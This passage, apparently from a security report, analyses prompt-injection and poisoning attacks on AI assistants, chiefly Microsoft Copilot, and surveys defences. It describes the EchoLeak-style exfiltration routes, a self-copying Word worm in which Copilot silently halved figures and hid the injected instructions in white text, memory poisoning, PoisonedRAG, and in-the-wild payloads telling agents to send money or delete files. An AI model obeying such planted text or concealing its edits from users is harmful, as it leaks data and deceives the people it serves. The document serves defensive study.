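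That problem calls for a provenance record that stays with the text when somebody moves it. Other code has to act on the record to block an attack, for instance by refusing to display images in any answer that drew on an outside passage. Provenance could also have kept Copilot's list of sources accurate. The retrieval code has a record of which emails it fetched, so the application could print the list itself, and no instruction in an email could change it. Both measures are deterministic, but maintaining the records is hard because an employee's memo may quote a supplier and a summary may mix ten documents. If the pipeline labels all text derived from an outside source as untrusted, the label will soon cover much of the archive, and staff will learn to ignore a warning that appears on most answers.

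Aim Labs proposed a more specific target for defences. It calls EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation" because an instruction from an untrusted email made the model use trusted data unrelated to that email. Ravia argues that a precise name helps engineers build a precise defence, as happened with the stack overflow, a type of memory error. Willison (2025) thinks the problem is old and needs no new term, because models cannot take a token's source into account once they process it. If Willison is right, code outside the model has to detect the violation, and that code also needs the provenance records.

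Other fixes accept that the model may obey the email and instead stop the data from leaving. Removing outside links and images from answers is deterministic, but the filter must recognise everything the chat window would turn into a link or image. An application can do this more reliably by allowing only a short list of harmless formatting and displaying everything else as plain text. Users then lose outside images and clickable links to outside websites. This matters little for questions about internal files, but it would make an assistant that also researches suppliers on the web awkward to use.

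Narrowing the list of permitted sites is also a deterministic defence, since the browser enforces the list. Reddy and Gujral recommend listing only the addresses that the application needs, with no entry that covers every part of a large site. Answers would then no longer show images from other sites. Maintenance is the more persistent drawback, because somebody must check that no listed site will fetch outside addresses for a visitor, and check again whenever a listed site adds a feature. Another option is a relay that serves an image only if the application has cryptographically signed its address. The model cannot produce the signature, so the relay rejects any address that an attacker gets the model to write.

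### Reprompt, SearchLeak and later disclosures

In 2026, researchers disclosed four more sets of flaws in Copilot products. Varonis, another security company, found three of them, and the former Aim Labs team, now called Cato AI Labs, found the fourth.

| Disclosure | Product | What the victim did | How the data left | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Image request relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
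| Reprompt, January 2026 | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | Copilot's own web requests | By January 2026 |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Copilot Enterprise Search | Clicked a link | Image request relayed by Bing | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | Copilot's own web requests | August 2026 |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | Image request, link in a saved file, or code | September to November 2026 |

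Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. The victim clicked a link to the real Copilot website. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot carried out as if the victim had typed it. Copilot's safeguard removed private details from only the first web request, so they got through when the request was repeated. The attacker's server could then send new instructions based on each reply, even after the victim had closed the chat. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that, in a test, the researchers obtained the target's name and location, and details of events mentioned in past chats. The attack did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

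Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported that the same kind of link worked on Copilot's search tool for businesses. The potential damage was greater because the tool searches with the user's full permissions. It could reach meeting notes, emails containing security codes, and files on salaries or planned acquisitions.

Microsoft converted any image in the answer into harmless text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The list of permitted sites would still have blocked the attacker's own server, but it included Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from whatever address it receives. Bing was already on the list that Aim Labs published in its account of EchoLeak a year earlier. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams but left Bing, which had the same ability,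 on the list.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's notice about SearchLeak, rates the flaw as critical but gives it a CVSS score of only 6.5, which takes into account that the victim has to click. The notice records no exploitation, and Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the problem.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on the consumer version of Copilot. One click could expose data from accounts the victim had connected to it, such as Gmail and Google Drive. Varonis found an important detail by asking Copilot why an attack of this kind would not work and following up on its explanations. A separate flaw affected users who asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page. The page could add a lasting instruction to Copilot's memory of that user, and changing the password did not remove it. Microsoft issued the patches about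 eight months after Varonis reported its findings in December 2025.

Like EchoLeak, the ReLeak attacks began with an email that the victim did not need to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), one safeguard that failed was a documented block on outgoing traffic from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

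Several of the failed controls were deterministic but had gaps. The link filter missed one notation, the Reprompt safeguard missed repeated requests, and the SearchLeak conversion happened too late. Varonis recommends cleaning an answer as it is displayed, and treating any permitted site that fetches web addresses for its users as a possible route for leaking data.

### Private passages drawn out by questions

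A person who can question a RAG system does not need the hostile document or the hidden way to send data out that EchoLeak relied on to obtain private data, because the system sends its answers directly to that person. For example, if a clinic offers patients an assistant that consults records of earlier cases, someone who describes a symptom might receive a useful reply that also contains another patient's name and diagnosis.

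In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much an automated questioner could collect in this way. They built test systems on three collections: online medical consultations, emails from the energy company Enron, and artificial financial records. Their program sent 250 questions that looked ordinary but also asked the model to reveal the passages it had retrieved. It used the answers to estimate which subjects it had not yet covered and chose its next questions accordingly.

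The program extracted 574 different private passages from the medical collection when the system used a small Llama 2 model, compared with 445 for the best earlier method. Much of the improvement came from the variety of its questions. One older method extracted 650 passages, but only 103 were distinct. On the Enron emails, 86.4 per cent of the questions extracted at least one item of personal information, such as a phone number or email address.

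The researchers tested Llama 2, Qwen2 and GPT-4, which have since been superseded, in systems they built themselves, so the figures do not give a leakage rate for current commercial products. The general pattern is still useful to designers. Leakage rose when the system retrieved more passages for each question, and fell when it required a closer match between question and passage. Tightening either setting may also give honest users less complete answers. Limiting the number of questions would help against rapid automated querying, but a busy employee might ask 250 questions in a month.

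### Permission checks at retrieval

A more dependable defence is to withhold from the model any passage that the user is not allowed to read. In many pipelines, indexing software reads the whole archive through one account with broad access and stores everything in a single index. Unless the developers add a permission check, a trainee's question can retrieve a passage from the directors' pay file, even though the trainee cannot open that file.

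In permission-aware retrieval, the indexing software labels each chunk with the people or groups who may open the original document. When the trainee asks a question, the retrieval code identifies them through the company's login system and searches only the chunks they may see. The model never receives the pay file, so no phrasing of the question can make it repeat the contents. This is a deterministic control, unlike instructing the model to keep salaries confidential.

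If the code picks the ten closest chunks from the whole archive and then removes the forbidden ones, the trainee may be left with nothing, even when the eleventh chunk was permitted and contained the answer. Searching only the permitted chunks avoids this, although it can slow down a search over a large index. The stored permissions also have to stay current. If a manager withdraws someone's access to a folder on Monday and the index copies the change on Friday, the assistant can still reveal the folder's contents to that person for four days. The assistant's summaries and notes need the restrictions of every document they draw on, or they become unprotected copies.

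Permission checks did not prevent EchoLeak, because Copilot was already limited to what the employee could read, and the attack leaked that material. The checks did limit the loss to one person's access, so giving each employee access to fewer files reduces what such an attack can leak. Permission checks also don't help where everyone who may ask questions may search the entire store, as in the clinic example. The clinic would have to remove identifying details from the records before indexing them, or keep the records out of the assistant.

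### Evidence of use by real attackers

Nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak. Aim Labs knew of no affected customer, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed there were none. Varonis has seen no use of CoSnitch, and Cato AI Labs knows of no use of ReLeak, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls the work a campaign by hackers. Microsoft's statements carry some weight because it can look for traces on its own servers. The discoverers cannot see other people's traffic, and a successful leak would look much like an ordinary request for an image or a web page.

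Three studies in 2026 looked for injections on the public web, where they are easier to observe than in private mailboxes. In April, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, had the Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine cases were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, requests to summarise a page in a certain way, and efforts to keep AI systems off a site. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, all of them simple, and no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

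The number of malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could represent a few pages or many. The archive omits most social media and contains no private email, which was the route EchoLeak used. A search for known phrases also misses unusual ones.

The same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One page tells AI agents to send 5,000 dollars through PayPal, another to delete files, and a third to hand over a secret access key. The third may be part of a puzzle, because it also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest. Other pages ask for a poem about corn or repeated mentions of cows. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using web-based injection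 as a weapon. The report shows that such instructions are online and that some describe harmful acts, but it identifies no victim, payment or deleted file.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts that Google left out. Among 1.2 billion web addresses, the researchers confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most came from a few recurring templates. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions in at most 8 per cent of cases, and smaller models that received the page as plain text followed them most often. Keeping the page's structure reduced compliance, which is another reason for document pipelines to preserve formatting in the files they pass to a model.

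The phishing emails that Barracuda described in October 2026 are closer to EchoLeak because criminals put the instructions in email. Mascellino reports that the sample Barracuda examined looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader. If the reader overlooked the message, the hidden text could make an AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. Another example, an invoice email, contained instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details, much like the invented timber supplier case.

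Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not mention any assistant obeying the text or any company losing money. But the emails show that criminals now write for the assistant as well as the reader. Neither example needed a hidden channel for sending data out, so blocking outside images would not have stopped either one. For cases like the invoice, Barracuda advises having a person approve payments and changes to supplier details.

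## Hidden instructions that copy themselves between Word documents

On 28 July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed, in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, an attack on Copilot for Word, the version of Microsoft's assistant that drafts and edits documents. Instructions hidden in a source document made Copilot alter the document it was writing and copy the instructions into it. The copied instructions could then affect the next document in the same way, so deleting the original file might not end the attack.

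Måløy calls this an AI worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Ordinary worms spread without help, but each step here requires somebody to draft or edit with Copilot while the infected file is among its sources, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Smith reports in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that the test showed no effect from merely receiving or opening the file. The hidden text contains no program code, so a clean antivirus scan does not show that a document is safe to give to Copilot.

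### The altered financial report

In Måløy's example, an employee preparing a financial report downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that an attacker has compromised the site. The analysis contains hidden instructions. When the employee gives it to Copilot as source material, Copilot changes the company's internal figures in the report and adds the instructions to the end. The employee saves and shares the report. Later, a colleague uses it as a source for another report, and Copilot again changes the figures and adds the instructions.

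In the demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. Copilot also wrote the copied instructions in white, and it did not tell the user about either change. In a mode called Work IQ, Copilot searches the user's OneDrive storage for relevant documents, so it can find the hostile file without the user selecting it.

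The harm continues after the original file is gone because every infected report contains a complete copy of the instructions. If staff used each infected report as a source for two more, there would be 62 others five rounds after the first, and most of the people who wrote them would never have seen the market analysis. Deleting the analysis or repairing the website would not change any of these reports. The errors could also accumulate. If Copilot halves a sales figure of 400,000 in the first report, it could halve it again in the next, reducing it to 100,000.

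The colleague has little reason to suspect the report, because it comes from a known co-worker and sits in an internal folder. Any control that treats internal files as safer than outside ones, such as the retrieval rule Reddy and Gujral proposed after EchoLeak, would let it through. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) notes that the attack is also hard to trace because legitimate users create and edit the documents that spread it.

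Provenance can disappear this way without an attacker. *When AI summaries become your sources* (2026) describes AI-written project notes that staff later treat as evidence, although the chain of records no longer supports their claims. Måløy's attack exploits the same habit.

### Two mitigations in 144 days

Måløy gave Microsoft the exact prompts, videos and steps for reproducing the attack, along with 90 days' notice before disclosure. The two sides extended that period twice.

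| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft released the first mitigation, as part of a new editing feature called "Edit with Copilot" |
| 9 April | Måløy confirmed that the original wording no longer worked, then reproduced the attack with a new prompt that manipulated financial figures |
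| 14 July | Microsoft released the second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy disclosed the attack, 144 days after the first report |

The first mitigation stopped one prompt but not a different one with the same effect. The second relied on a newer model being harder to mislead. The upgrade may have made the attack less reliable, because reproducing an attack shows that it is still possible but not how often it succeeds. Both mitigations were in effect probabilistic controls, because an attacker could get past them by rewording the text.

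After the disclosure, Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher", but Måløy reported that the attack still worked on the day of disclosure. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft meant the specific prompts it had received. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Microsoft's measures blocked the original prompts, but modified ones still produced the same behaviour. Microsoft gave no date for a complete fix and described its approach as defence in depth. It advised customers to treat content from unknown sources with caution and to review AI-generated documents before sharing them.

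Måløy described the class of flaw but withheld the attack text. The agreed period had run out, no robust mitigation existed, and organisations could not reduce their exposure to a risk they did not know about. Publishing before a fix can also help attackers by showing them that the method works. Without the prompts, they must still write their own, although Måløy's experience in April suggests that a capable attacker could do so quickly. Withholding the prompts also makes it harder for customers to test their systems, but a test using one known prompt would reveal little about others. Smith found no public evidence in Måløy's report of attacks on real organisations.

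### Måløy's earlier reports and the poisoning of memory

Måløy had already published two reports in the same series. The first, from June 2026 according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, was about the poisoning of Copilot's memory, and the second was about instructions in emails. Måløy says they showed that outside content could influence Copilot's answers and, in some cases, potentially expose confidential information. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft has fixed the problems in both.

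The same round of disclosures included a flaw in Outlook Copilot, CVE-2026-55145. STAR Labs' *Outlook Copilot* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 6.3, an official fix and no known exploitation. According to Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, customers had to take some action to fix this flaw, whereas Microsoft repaired EchoLeak entirely on its own servers.

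An assistant's memory is the notes it keeps between conversations, such as a user's preferred writing style, details of past projects and standing instructions. In memory poisoning, an outsider plants an instruction or a false fact among these notes. Microsoft (2026) warned in February that this gives the outsider lasting influence over later conversations. Its researchers had found that 31 companies in 14 industries were already trying to plant such memories, mostly for promotion, using more than 50 prompts.

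An attacker who plants a note in an assistant's memory does not have to succeed within one conversation, as Microsoft (2026) explained in June. The note can take effect later, when the user asks about something else. By then defences may be weaker, and investigators will find it harder to connect the result with its cause. Assistants also often update their memory in the background, so a person who approves each visible action may never be asked to approve the note.

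A poisoned memory normally affects one user's assistant, while an infected Word document can reach anyone who reuses it. Copilot's memory is easier to inspect in one respect, because Microsoft displays the saved facts as a list, where an employee may notice a strange entry. The hidden instructions in an infected report look like white space at the end of the document.

### Morris II and the conditions for spreading

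Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated self-copying instructions in a laboratory in 2024. Their attack, named Morris II after the Morris worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988, targeted assistants that store incoming emails and retrieve them later to write new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the hostile text had three parts: one to make the model prioritise it, one to make the model repeat it, and one to do the damage. An infected assistant could send an email containing private details and a copy of the instructions, which the recipient's assistant would then store.

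The test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five of the emails that an infected assistant wrote compromised another assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant that wrote to 20 people with similar software would infect about four of their assistants. Infections increase as long as each one causes more than one new infection on average, so a modest success rate can be enough. The experiment showed that the method was feasible, but nobody has reported such a worm spreading through public email.

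Måløy's contribution was to show hidden instructions copying themselves in a commercial product that many offices already use. How fast they spread would depend on how often staff give Copilot reports that it helped to write. In other software, instructions can spread without relying on people. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents and demonstrations, includes one in which instructions spread between AI coding assistants through shared code. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a laboratory worm that moved between different agent products without any human action, through files the agents saved and later reloaded.

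### Keeping provenance when output becomes input

A defence for Word has to deal with both the altered figures and the copied instructions, because correcting the figures alone leaves a document that can infect the next one. Måløy suggests that each generated document carry a record of its source material and of the model's edits. The record would make an infection traceable, though it would not prevent an injection. A company that learned that the market analysis was hostile could list every report that drew on it, then every report that drew on those, instead of searching its whole archive.

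The application, not the model, should write this record, as with the list of sources in EchoLeak. Even then, the record may not carry over if an employee pastes a few paragraphs into a new file or converts the report to another format.

To stop an infection, the application could use the record to prevent Copilot from automatically selecting any document with an unreviewed outside source in its history. Smith recommends the simpler approach of storing approved source material separately from incoming files and avoiding broad requests that let the assistant choose its own sources. This would keep the downloaded analysis out of automatic searches but would not help an employee who attaches it deliberately. An infected report could also enter the approved folder if its reviewer checked only the visible content.

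### Scanning generated files as if they came from outside

Companies usually scan files when they arrive from outside, which misses an infected report that Copilot creates inside the company. Scanning every generated file before anyone can reuse it would close this gap, and the scan could look for the same signs of hidden text as the checks developed for PDFs.

Hidden text should be easier to check for in Copilot's output than in an old archive full of scans and accessibility text. There is rarely a good reason for Copilot's output to contain white text on a white page, so the application could remove such text or refuse to save the file. This deterministic control would have stopped the copying in Måløy's demonstration, but not the halving of the figures, because the halved figures look like any other numbers. It would also miss instructions that are hidden another way or written in plain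 view.

An injection classifier might recognise some of those instructions by their wording. Måløy doubts that a model can do this reliably, because it has to process the hostile text to classify it, and compares the method to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe. The comparison is too strong for a separate classifier that has no access to files or tools. Hostile text can cause such a classifier to mislabel a document, but not to alter a report. The mislabelled document still gets through, however, and adding a second model to check the first leaves the same problem.

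An imperfect scanner could still help limit the spread of hidden instructions. Suppose each infected report would otherwise lead to three more. A scanner that stopped 70 per cent of them would reduce the average to 0.9, and the infection would tend to die out. At 60 per cent the average would be 1.2, and the infection would keep growing. This calculation assumes that missing one copy doesn't make the scanner more likely to miss the next. But the copies may be nearly identical, and if they are, a scanner that misses the first will probably miss the rest.

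### Showing every change, and what reviewers can see

Copilot did not mention its changes to the user, so asking the model to list them would be no protection. The application can instead compare the document before and after the edit and display every difference. When Copilot edits an existing report, this would reveal each halved figure, and also the added instructions if the display makes text visible regardless of its original colour. Smith recommends using Word's Track Changes, version history or document comparison to check for changes.

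The method is less helpful when Copilot drafts a report from scratch, because there is no earlier version to compare. The user then has to check the draft against its sources. Software could help by flagging every figure that does not appear in the company's accounts. This would catch a halved sales total, but it would also flag legitimate sums and percentages that Copilot had calculated. People shown long lists of harmless differences would be more likely to approve them without reading.

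Reviewers can catch the altered figures if they know the correct ones or look them up. A finance director might notice that revenue had halved, but a colleague from another department might not, and both could miss a smaller change. Måløy and Microsoft both advise customers to review Copilot's output, but even careful reading cannot reveal invisible text. A reviewer may correct all the figures, approve the report and send it on with the instructions still inside. The next employee is then more likely to trust the report because it has been approved.

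Smith notes that Word's Document Inspector finds text marked with Word's "hidden" setting but misses white text on a white background. Reviewers can expose white text by setting all the text in a copy to the automatic colour, or by exporting the document as plain text. Few people will do this for every internal report, so the application would have to do it for them. If a suspicious file has already been used, Smith advises staff to stop sharing every document Copilot derived from it and to restore a known-good version, since deleting one suspicious line may leave other changes in place.

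## False documents planted in a searchable knowledge base

The infected reports in Måløy's demonstration contained hidden instructions, which a scanner can look for. An attacker who only wants the assistant to give a wrong answer does not need instructions and can simply plant a false document, such as the letter about the timber supplier's new bank. Researchers call this RAG poisoning. Unlike poisoned training data, the false document is in the index, so the operator can remove it without retraining the model.

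### How retrieval ranks passages

A retriever scores the stored passages against the question and passes on the few with the highest scores. A common score is cosine similarity. To compute it, the software multiplies the question's vector and the passage's vector number by number, adds the products, and divides the total by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

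Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate. Suppose the accountant's question about the supplier's bank account has the vector (0.8, 0.6). The genuine contract clause, at (0.96, 0.28), scores 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.94. The false letter, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96, and the canteen menu, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. All four vectors have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. A retriever that returned only one passage would return the letter.

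Vector similarity does not measure whether a passage is true, who wrote it or when. Two passages that give different account numbers for the same supplier have similar vectors because they are about the same subject. A model that repeats the false letter is working as its developers intended, so there is no disobedience for a monitor to detect.

### PoisonedRAG and its assumptions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this attack, in *PoisonedRAG*. They chose 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets, picked a wrong answer to each question, and had GPT-4 write five short passages supporting it. Each passage had to rank highly in searches for its question and lead the answering model to give the wrong answer. The simulated attacker could add passages to the knowledge base but could not read it or query the retriever or the answering model.

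When searching a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the questions. The size of the collection offered little protection because the retriever passed only five passages per question to the model, and on average 96 per cent of those were planted, leaving almost no genuine evidence to compare them with.

Zou and colleagues also compared different kinds of planted text. On the same collection, explicit instructions to give the wrong answer succeeded 62 per cent of the time, and plain false statements, without the wording that raised their rank, succeeded 69 per cent of the time. On a second collection, the false statements always succeeded and the instructions succeeded 93 per cent of the time. On the third, the instructions succeeded 71 per cent of the time and the false statements 57 per cent. Strings of meaningless characters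 designed only to rank highly reached the model almost every time but hardly ever changed the answer.

Later researchers questioned several features of this test, including its lack of a reranker, which many real systems use. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, repeated the attack with a different language model and 500 questions. It succeeded 72.6 per cent of the time without a reranker, and 34.8 or 31.6 per cent with one, depending on the reranker. The success rate of explicit instructions fell from 67.2 per cent to less than 5, while that of plain false statements fell only from 37 per cent to about 30. The reranker therefore gave the least protection against the text that looked most like an ordinary document. Yang and colleagues also found that attackers who write with the reranker in mind can still succeed.

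*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that many attacks weaken substantially after reranking, and that the results depend heavily on how the pipeline splits documents into chunks. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), every attack became less effective when the researchers expanded the knowledge base, which suggests that the original collections contained unusually little genuine text to compete with the planted passages.

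*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) shows that one planted passage per question can be enough, which makes the attack easier than the assumption of five passages suggested. When Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the one-passage attack, both succeeded about 85 per cent of the time without a reranker, and the better version still succeeded 27 per cent of the time with a reranker.

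### What happens to a planted document in a full pipeline

Many experiments give the hostile document directly to the model, so they miss attacks that would have failed at an earlier stage. Yin, Wang and colleagues measured each stage separately in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), using product search on Amazon data. Their attacks were meant to get a product recommended rather than to spread false facts, but the documents had to pass through the same stages.

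In their pipeline, a retriever picked ten product descriptions, a language model reranked them, and the top five went to a generator, which recommended three. The researchers altered the description of a product that the reranker had placed tenth, which the generator would not otherwise have received, then rebuilt the index and ran the search again. They tried seven attack methods on 200 searches with each of two retrievers, one that matches words and one that compares vectors.

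Each figure in the table is a percentage of all the altered documents, averaged across the two retrievers. The first column of figures comes from a comparison test in which the researchers kept the original search results and swapped in the altered description before reranking, so that retrieval could not drop it.

| How the attacker produced the added text | Recommended with retrieval fixed | Retrieved | Reached the generator | Recommended in the full pipeline |
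|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command to override the task | 43.5 | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| LLM-written, in the form of a review | 55.0 | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 |
| LLM-written, in the form of reasoning | 49.5 | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 |
| LLM-written, refined by a branching search | 56.8 | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| Mathematically optimised strings (average of three methods) | 1.8 | 74.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The retriever missed about 40 per cent of the documents containing the fixed command, because the added words made the description less relevant to the search. The persuasive text written by a language model stayed on topic, and most of those documents were still retrieved. The reasoning version did slightly better in the full pipeline than when retrieval was held constant, because the retriever ranked it higher.

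When Yin and colleagues held retrieval fixed, adding the reranker raised the average success of the attacks because it often promoted the altered documents. This seems to conflict with what Yang and colleagues found, but they used small rerankers trained on harmless material from the same field, while Yin and colleagues used a general language model that the planted text could also influence. Operators therefore cannot assume that adding a reranker will make a system safer.

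Suppose, for illustration, that a planted document has a 0.6 chance of surviving retrieval, a 0.5 chance of reaching the model if it survives, and a 0.4 chance of influencing the answer if it reaches the model. Its overall chance of influencing the answer is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. A test that handed the document straight to the model would measure 0.4, more than three times the real risk. A defence that halved any one of the three chances would reduce the overall chance to 0.06. Even at 0.12, an attacker who planted a document for each of 20 questions could expect two or three wrong answers.

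The percentages in the table cannot be multiplied this way, because each already includes the losses at earlier stages. For the fixed command, the separate chances at each stage are about 0.59, 0.35 and 0.72, which multiply to the 14.8 per cent in the last column.

Yin and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B, for both reranking and generation, and gave it only product titles and descriptions. A real shop also has sales figures and customer ratings, which are harder to forge. The attack success rates could differ considerably in a company archive.

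### Injection classifiers and text without instructions

Yin and colleagues also ran three off-the-shelf classifiers on the altered descriptions and measured their F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scored 95.6 per cent on the fixed command, which contained the explicit markers of an injection, but between 0 and 0.5 per cent on the three kinds of persuasive text. Llama Guard scored below 20 per cent on all three kinds, and Qwen3Guard scored 42.3 per cent on one and 1 per cent on the other two. The classifiers were therefore best at catching an attack that the pipeline had already weakened, and they missed nearly all of the two most successful attacks.

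The researchers then trained Prompt Guard further on examples from 104 searches, which raised its average score to 96.9 per cent. In a more realistic mix, with one altered document for every nine clean ones, about 29 per cent of its alarms were false. The test used new searches but the same seven attack methods, so it shows that a classifier can learn known styles of attack, but its handling of a new style was not tested.

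False facts are even harder to detect than persuasive sales text, which at least has a recognisable style. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a detector that reads the user's question together with the retrieved text. The detector found 99.4 per cent of the attacks in its own test set but almost none of PoisonedRAG's passages. Rai trained it to detect instructions that conflict with the user's request, and a fluent false statement about what the user asked creates no such conflict.

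### Who may add documents, and records of where they came from

Operators have good reason to control what enters the index, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. Zou and colleagues describe three ways to plant a false document: editing a public source such as Wikipedia, publishing a web page that the system will collect, and adding a file from inside the company. They cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents.

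Deterministic controls can limit what enters the knowledge base. A company can restrict the indexing software to an approved list of folders and sites, and let only a few named people add to them. Permission to ask questions should not include permission to add documents. The assistant needs the same restriction for the notes it files.

The accounts mailbox has to accept mail from outsiders, but it can have its own index. The assistant could search that index when asked what the timber supplier has sent, and use only the approved supplier record when asked where to send money. The false letter would still be searchable, but it would not affect the payment details the assistant gives.

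Controlling who can write to the knowledge base fails against a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen an approver's password. It also fails when an approver cannot tell that a document is false. Approving a website also approves whatever it publishes later, including changes made by an intruder. The pipeline can store a fixed copy of each approved page and require a new review when the page changes, but this adds work and makes the information less current.

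Each document should have a source record, or provenance, showing who supplied it, when it arrived and which account added it. The retrieval code can then prefer the finance department's files for questions about payments. The record shows where a statement came from but not whether it is true. If an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox, a false letter sent from it will still have an accurate record.

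### Comparing documents with one another

An attacker who plants several passages to support one false answer tends to make them similar. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to search for planted documents before anyone asks a question.

CleanBase links each document in the knowledge base to the ten most similar to it. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores from a sample of the links, and keeps only links that score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Finally, it removes cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

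Jin and colleagues tested the method on six collections and compared it with DataSentinel and an older version of Prompt Guard, which both classify each document separately. The table gives averages across the collections.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Missed: commands to ignore earlier instructions | Missed: PoisonedRAG passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 27.9% | 0% | 35.6% |
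| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 30.6% | 98.4% |
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 0.3% | 5.7% |

Removing the documents CleanBase flagged cut PoisonedRAG's average success rate from 52.7 to 8.3 per cent. CleanBase missed 34.2 per cent of the planted passages in the version of the attack where the attacker knows the retriever's internal workings.

CleanBase cannot detect one or two planted documents, because a clique needs three. In one collection with no defence, planting two documents instead of five lowered the attack's success from 42 to 29 per cent, but CleanBase gave no protection against the two. Attackers can also vary their wording. When Jin and colleagues had a language model rewrite the passages to differ from one another, CleanBase missed 20 per cent of them. When the attacker also knew the details of the detector and the retriever, CleanBase missed 96 per cent. These changes usually made the attack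 less effective, but CleanBase reduced the best-informed attacker's average success only from 38.7 to 37.3 per cent.

On the collection of 2.68 million passages, CleanBase also wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 48,000. This had little effect on most questions because other passages contained the same information. The researchers then wrote questions specifically about documents that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged. The share of these questions for which the system retrieved the right document fell from 93.8 to 85 per cent. Retrieval from company archives could get worse still, because monthly reports, standard contracts and successive drafts of a policy are naturally alike. An operator would do better to set flagged groups aside for review than to delete them automatically.

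### Answering from each document separately

If most of the retrieved documents are genuine, the system can look for agreement among them. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the question once from each document and discards any document that does not contain an answer. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Ten documents require ten separate answers and up to 45 comparisons.

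The software next finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. The model writes its final answer from that set alone. For example, if four documents give the supplier's old account number and one gives a new one, the software keeps the four and discards the fifth.

Shen and colleagues tested this by planting one hostile document among ten. With GPT-4o-mini and one set of factual questions, an ordinary system answered 66.6 per cent correctly without an attack and 31.2 per cent when the hostile document ranked first. ReliabilityRAG answered 66 per cent correctly without an attack and 59.6 per cent with one, so it prevented most of the loss from the attack and barely reduced accuracy without one. These attacks used injected instructions, but planted falsehoods produced similar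 trends.

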